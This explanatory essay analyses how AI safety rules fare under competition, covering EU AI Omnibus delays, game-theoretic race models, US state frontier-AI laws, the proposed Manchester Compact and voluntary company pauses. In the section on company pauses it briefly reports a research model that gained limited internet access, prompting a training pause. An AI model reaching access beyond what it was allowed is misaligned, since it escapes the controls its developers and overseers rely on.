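The AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. Apart from outright bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or reads X-rays. Providers of these systems must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible, and ensure accuracy and security. None of these duties had taken effect when the Commission proposed to delay them. The table compares the Commission's proposal with the final law. Its description of the proposal comes from Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026).

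| Provision | Commission proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems (originally August 2026) | Six months after standards are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) | Twelve months after standards are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
| Public register of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | Duty to register removed | Duty kept, with less to report |
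| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies' duty removed | Companies must support it but need not ensure a set level |
| Sensitive data for finding and correcting bias | Allowed for all AI systems | Allowed for all AI systems if strictly necessary |
| Labels on AI-generated content, for existing systems | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| AI that makes sexual images of people without consent | No new rule | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

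Under the Commission's plan, the high-risk duties could have started early if the technical standards had been ready. The final law instead uses the latest possible dates, as CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, had asked. This probably made little difference, because the standards are very late. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

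The AI Act's duties for software that reads X-rays in hospitals will not start until August 2028, four years after the Act entered into force, because medical devices are regulated products. EU medical device law applies in the meantime, but it was not written to deal with problems such as bias in training data.

Previously, the AI Act let only providers of high-risk systems use special category data, which includes health data, to look for bias. The final law also lets any other organisation that supplies or uses an AI system do so, under strict conditions. For example, a hospital could check patients' diagnoses to see whether its appointment software gives disabled people later slots. This widens the exceptions to the GDPR's Article 9 ban, so it weakens the legal text a little, though for a purpose that may protect those patients. Truth on the Market finds it odd that developers who deliberately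 use sensitive data to check for bias now have a firm legal basis, while those who collect it by accident, which is far more common, must wait for the Data Omnibus to get one.

The AI Omnibus did not delay the rules for the most capable general-purpose models. These rules are the closest to AI safety in the narrow sense of preventing disasters. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that these duties continue.

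Critics disagree about what the law achieved. Naranjo and Day, writing for the campaign group Liberties, call it a serious step backwards that leaves people exposed to errors and discrimination for longer (*Digital Omnibus Moves Forward, Trampling Fundamental Rights*). Raposo thinks the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026). Both sides agree that the main effect was delay.

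### Why the AI Omnibus passed first

The main reason legislators have agreed on the AI Omnibus but not the Data Omnibus is that only the AI Omnibus had a deadline. Without a deal, the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems would have started on 2 August 2026 without the standards that tell companies how to comply. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) describes six months of negotiations on a very tight schedule, ending in an agreement at 4:30 a.m. on 7 May. If nobody agrees on the Data Omnibus, the GDPR continues, so opponents of the Data Omnibus can block it by waiting, whereas opponents of the AI Omnibus had to defend a start date that most people considered unworkable.

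The high-risk duties also had few defenders with experience of them, since nobody had yet used them to challenge a hiring system or a faulty scanner. Many EU countries were late in naming the authorities that would enforce the duties, so the future enforcers were poorly placed to object. The data protection authorities commented on the AI Omnibus but supported its general aim and opposed only parts of it, such as ending the duty to register. By contrast, they could cite decades of cases on the definition of personal data.

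The AI Omnibus was also simpler in content, since legislators can agree on a date more easily than on when a coded scan stops being personal data. It nearly failed over its most complicated question, whether to exempt regulated products from the AI Act. Parliament wanted to exempt all of them, including medical devices, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, lobbied other governments for this. According to Caroli, machinery was the only one of twelve sectors to leave the Act's framework.

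Competitiveness explains less of the delay than politicians' language suggests. Arba Kokalari, who co-led Parliament's work on the law, told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", as the European Parliament's *AI Act* records. But the reason given in the law itself, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is that standards and national authorities were late. A government with no foreign rivals would have had the same problem. Competitiveness better explains the provisions unrelated to the deadline, such as lighter duties for medium-sized companies and the softer rule on staff training. The Commission estimated that the training change accounted for more than half of the €429.5 million its proposal would have saved businesses each year.

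Support was also broad. Parliament adopted its negotiating position by 569 votes to 45 in March, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and the final text by 423 to 57 in June. Enthusiasm fell between the two votes, as abstentions rose from 23 to 174, but few members wanted to keep the original date.

### What protects data rules

Data protection has several defences that AI safety rules mostly lack.

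| Defence | Data protection rules | AI safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional right | Yes, in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights | No specific right |
| Independent regulator | Required by the Charter | The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission |
| Courts | People can sue, and have overturned major agreements | Few ways for individuals to sue under the safety laws themselves |
| Adequacy | Countries that weaken their law risk losing free data flows | No equivalent |
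| Practice | Laws since 1970 | Most duties are new or have not started |

The constitutional right to data protection may matter most because legislators can't amend it in an omnibus. Article 8 of the Charter gives everyone this right and requires an independent authority to check compliance. If the EU repealed much of the GDPR, its top court could strike down the repeal. The Charter also protects life and health, but no court has ruled that these rights require a country to test AI models before release. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its single market, and legislators used the same power to delay it.

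The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and the AI Omnibus gave it more powers over systems built on those models. But the office is part of the Commission, which proposed the delay, whereas the data protection authorities could publicly oppose the Commission's plans for the GDPR.

The AI Act lets people complain to a regulator about a high-risk system but gives them no right to compensation. In 2025 the Commission abandoned a proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. New EU rules on defective products, which cover software, will fill part of the gap from 9 December 2026, but they help only after someone has been harmed. Under data protection law, by contrast, Max Schrems brought down the Privacy Shield without having to show that anyone had misused his data.

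AI safety rules have a partial substitute for adequacy in the AI Act, which applies to any developer that offers a system in the EU, wherever it is based. This protects Europeans as customers, but it doesn't give the US or China the kind of reason to keep their own rules strict that the adequacy decision gives Britain.

The American record supports the view that new rules are easier to remove. HTI-5 kept the long-standing security requirements for health record software but ended a duty, less than two years old, to disclose facts about predictive tools. That duty was the closest thing to an AI safety rule in the health data record.

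### Harm that crosses borders

In the earlier two-country example, both countries stayed strict when c = 5 because each bore all the harm from loosening its own rules. This is roughly true of health data, since a leak from an English hospital mostly hurts people in England. It is less true of AI, because a model that helps criminals attack computer systems can do as much damage abroad as at home.

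If half of the harm now falls on the other country, a country that loosens alone gains 3 in investment and loses only 2.5 at home, so it ends up 0.5 ahead. The strict country loses 3 in investment and 2.5 in imported harm, or 5.5 in total. A's result comes first in each cell.

| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | 0, 0 | −5.5, 0.5 |
| **A loosens** | 0.5, −5.5 | −5, −5 |

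If B stays strict, A does better to loosen, since 0.5 is more than 0. If B loosens, A still does better to loosen, since −5 is more than −5.5. The same is true for B, so both loosen. No investment moves, and each country suffers 2.5 in harm from its own looser rules and 2.5 from the other's. Both end at −5, which is worse than the −2 in the original example. Neither would have accepted the harm from loosening if all of it had fallen at home.

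A country therefore loosens when the domestic share of the harm is smaller than the investment at stake. If c were 100, the domestic half would be 50, and no government would accept that for an investment worth 3. The most serious AI risks are hard cases because they are large but uncertain. Suppose that one country's loosening adds a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost each country 100. The expected loss at home is 2, so both loosen and each ends at −4. If the added chance were 4%, the expected loss would be 4, and both would stay strict. The decision depends on whether officials believe the added chance is above or below 3%, and nobody can measure it that precisely.

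This makes the burden of proof even more important than it is for health data, because neither side could prove its case.

### Published models of AI races

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, modelled the same problem for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. More safety slows the team down, and the fastest team wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. The model also includes enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team is equally happy whoever wins safely, to 1, where a rival's safe victory is as bad to that team as a disaster.

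In the simplest version, the teams don't know how skilled anyone is, and they all settle on the same level of safety:

safety = weight of skill ÷ (number of teams × enmity), up to a maximum of 1.

The weight of skill measures how much ability matters to winning, compared with cutting corners. If it is 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose full safety, because 1 ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 1. With the same technology but an enmity of 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 50%, while five teams bring it to 80%.

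Official talk of a race can increase the enmity in this model. If a minister persuades a country that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe, cutting corners on safety looks more reasonable. Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that the danger can also grow when teams know more about each other's abilities, because a leader that knows its lead is small has a strong reason to cut back on safety. Policies that require companies to publish what their models can do could therefore add to the danger, though outsiders may also be able to use the published information to see when a company is cutting corners.

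The model is limited because it assumes one winner, one disaster and no governments, and it treats safety purely as a cost, although customers may avoid an unreliable product. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found in *To Regulate or Not* that when a race can be won quickly, companies that ignore safety tend to win, to society's detriment. In a longer race, strict rules do more harm than good under some conditions because society would benefit from more risk. They also warned that believing there is a race can start one, even if the belief was false at first.

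Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, are more hopeful. They argue that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust each other, share the gains, lose little if a rival breaks its word, gain little by breaking their own, and would all suffer if one of them had an accident. The last condition seems to hold for AI, since a disaster at one company would probably bring stricter rules for all. The others are harder to meet in a market where a few companies compete for the same customers and staff.

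### Where the comparison with health data fails

Patients can withdraw their data, as many did in England in 2021, but nobody can opt out of the risk that criminals will use someone else's model in a cyberattack. Opting out was the defence that worked fastest for health data. AI safety rules lack it, so they depend more on legislators, regulators and journalists.

Vogel's California effect may spread requirements to test AI models before release more easily than it spreads consent rules. A government can test a finished model for dangerous abilities, just as it can test a car's exhaust, but it cannot tell from a finished product whether people consented to the use of their data. Rules on how a company protects or uses a model internally would be harder to check from abroad.

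Thousands of hospitals and suppliers handle health data, but only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so a regulator can watch all of them. Rules that apply only to companies with huge revenues also don't have to be affordable for small hospitals. But a government may find it hard to be firm with a company it considers essential to the national economy.

Rivalry also gives governments a reason to keep some safety rules but not others. Requirements to protect AI models from theft are likely to last because, like the American limits on bulk data sales, they keep something valuable from a rival. Requirements to delay a release until testing is finished don't offer that benefit.

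### American state laws and attempts to override them

The United States offers the best test so far, because states have passed AI safety laws while the federal government has treated them as a handicap in competing with China. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt to override state laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

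States went ahead with AI safety laws anyway. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar publication requirement and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and will require annual independent audits from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

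Each later law added something to California's. This is the opposite of what Cary feared in company law, probably because developers can't avoid the rules by moving. New York's law covers developers based elsewhere that offer their models there. A company that has written a safety plan for California can reuse most of it in New York, so the extra cost is small.

But the laws are weaker than their sponsors first wanted. In 2024, California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their models for safety and be able to shut them down, and let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it after technology companies warned that it would drive developers away. In his veto message, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. New York's legislature approved fines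 of up to $10 million for a first violation, but the governor had them reduced to $1 million. As with health data, legislators kept the provisions that cost companies the least and gave up some of the most demanding ones.

These laws can also weaken without anyone voting to change them. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing, the law will cover fewer of them each year, much as HIPAA covers fewer American health records as patients move them into apps. State officials must review the definitions annually, but only the legislature can change them.

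In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the override would apply to laws on AI development, and that the draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind every six months. The draft would also write existing federal AI programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Congress has not passed it.

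This draft could strengthen some protections while weakening others, so it is not a simple case of erosion. It would require audits every six months, more often than Illinois does, under a single national standard. But it would also stop states from going beyond the federal rules for three years, so a state that noticed a new danger could do little about it during that time. HIPAA sets only a minimum, which allowed Washington State to add its own health privacy law. Whether Americans would be safer under the draft depends on how thorough the federal audits were and who could see the results.

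So far, competition has not led the United States to repeal any of the main state safety laws, but it has made them milder, and their survival still depends on Congress and the courts. These laws mostly require disclosure, the kind of duty that HTI-5 removed from health software.

### The Manchester Compact and company pauses

If countries do better when they all keep strict rules, they have a reason to agree to keep them. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that nations agree to keep humans in control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

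In the two-country example, such an agreement would help more with AI than with health data. When all the harm stayed at home and c was 2, an agreement to stay strict reduced each country's losses by 2. When harm crosses borders, it reduces them by 5. The gain from cheating also falls from 1 to 0.5. But a country whose partner cheats would lose 5.5 instead of 3, so governments would want ways to check on each other before they signed.

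The compact will hold, as the agreement on bank capital has, only if the United States and China join or if companies from countries that stay out lose access to valuable markets. Otherwise it will fail, as the European tax on interest payments did. So far the proposal is a list of principles, closer to China's ethical guidelines on genetic data than to a binding rule.

It may also delay stricter rules at home. A parliamentary committee called in September for a British AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is reasonable, since a British law alone would do little about models built in California. But waiting for other governments to act could take a long time, and that delay would be a form of "political drag".

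Some companies have slowed AI development without a law requiring it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now trains such models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

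A simple race model would not predict these pauses, so either the companies feel less pressure than the model assumes or they see more danger. A pause may also be good publicity when governments are considering new laws. The pauses were short, too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Unlike a hospital bound by the GDPR, a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

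### Are AI safety rules more fragile, or does danger protect them?

On the pessimistic reading, AI safety rules will weaken faster than health data rules did. They have no constitutional right behind them, their regulators are new, and many of their requirements have not taken effect, so legislators can delay them without taking away anything voters already have. Much of the harm they prevent would fall on other countries or has never happened. The AI Omnibus fits this reading well. So does the new power it gives the Commission to limit some of the AI Act's requirements where other product laws give equivalent protection, because regulators will have to judge what counts as equivalent, and few people will follow those decisions.

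On the optimistic reading, people defend rules against dangers they can see, and AI is producing more such dangers each year. The AI Omnibus, a law meant to reduce regulation, also supports this reading. In the winter of 2025–26, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, created millions of sexual images of people without their consent. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* links the law's new ban to that scandal. The Commission had not proposed the ban, but Parliament and the national governments both added it, and it applies within months of the law's passage.

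The health data record suggests that visible harm is not enough to bring about stronger rules. Even after the Change Healthcare breach, HHS postponed the stronger Security Rule when hospitals objected to the cost. The Grok ban was much cheaper for businesses, because few legitimate ones need to make sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators seem to act quickly when the victims are easy to identify and the rule costs legitimate companies little. Safety rules for the most capable models meet neither condition before an accident. After one, there would be identifiable victims, but the rules could still be expensive, because a required delay might cause a leading developer to lose its lead.

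The two readings lead to different predictions about the AI Act. The high-risk duties for stand-alone systems start on 2 December 2027, and most of the standards whose absence justified the first delay are still missing. If the standards are late again, the pessimistic reading implies another postponement, and companies could cite the first delay as a precedent. If the standards are ready on time, or if a hiring or credit system causes a scandal as visible as Grok's, the duties have a good chance of starting as planned.
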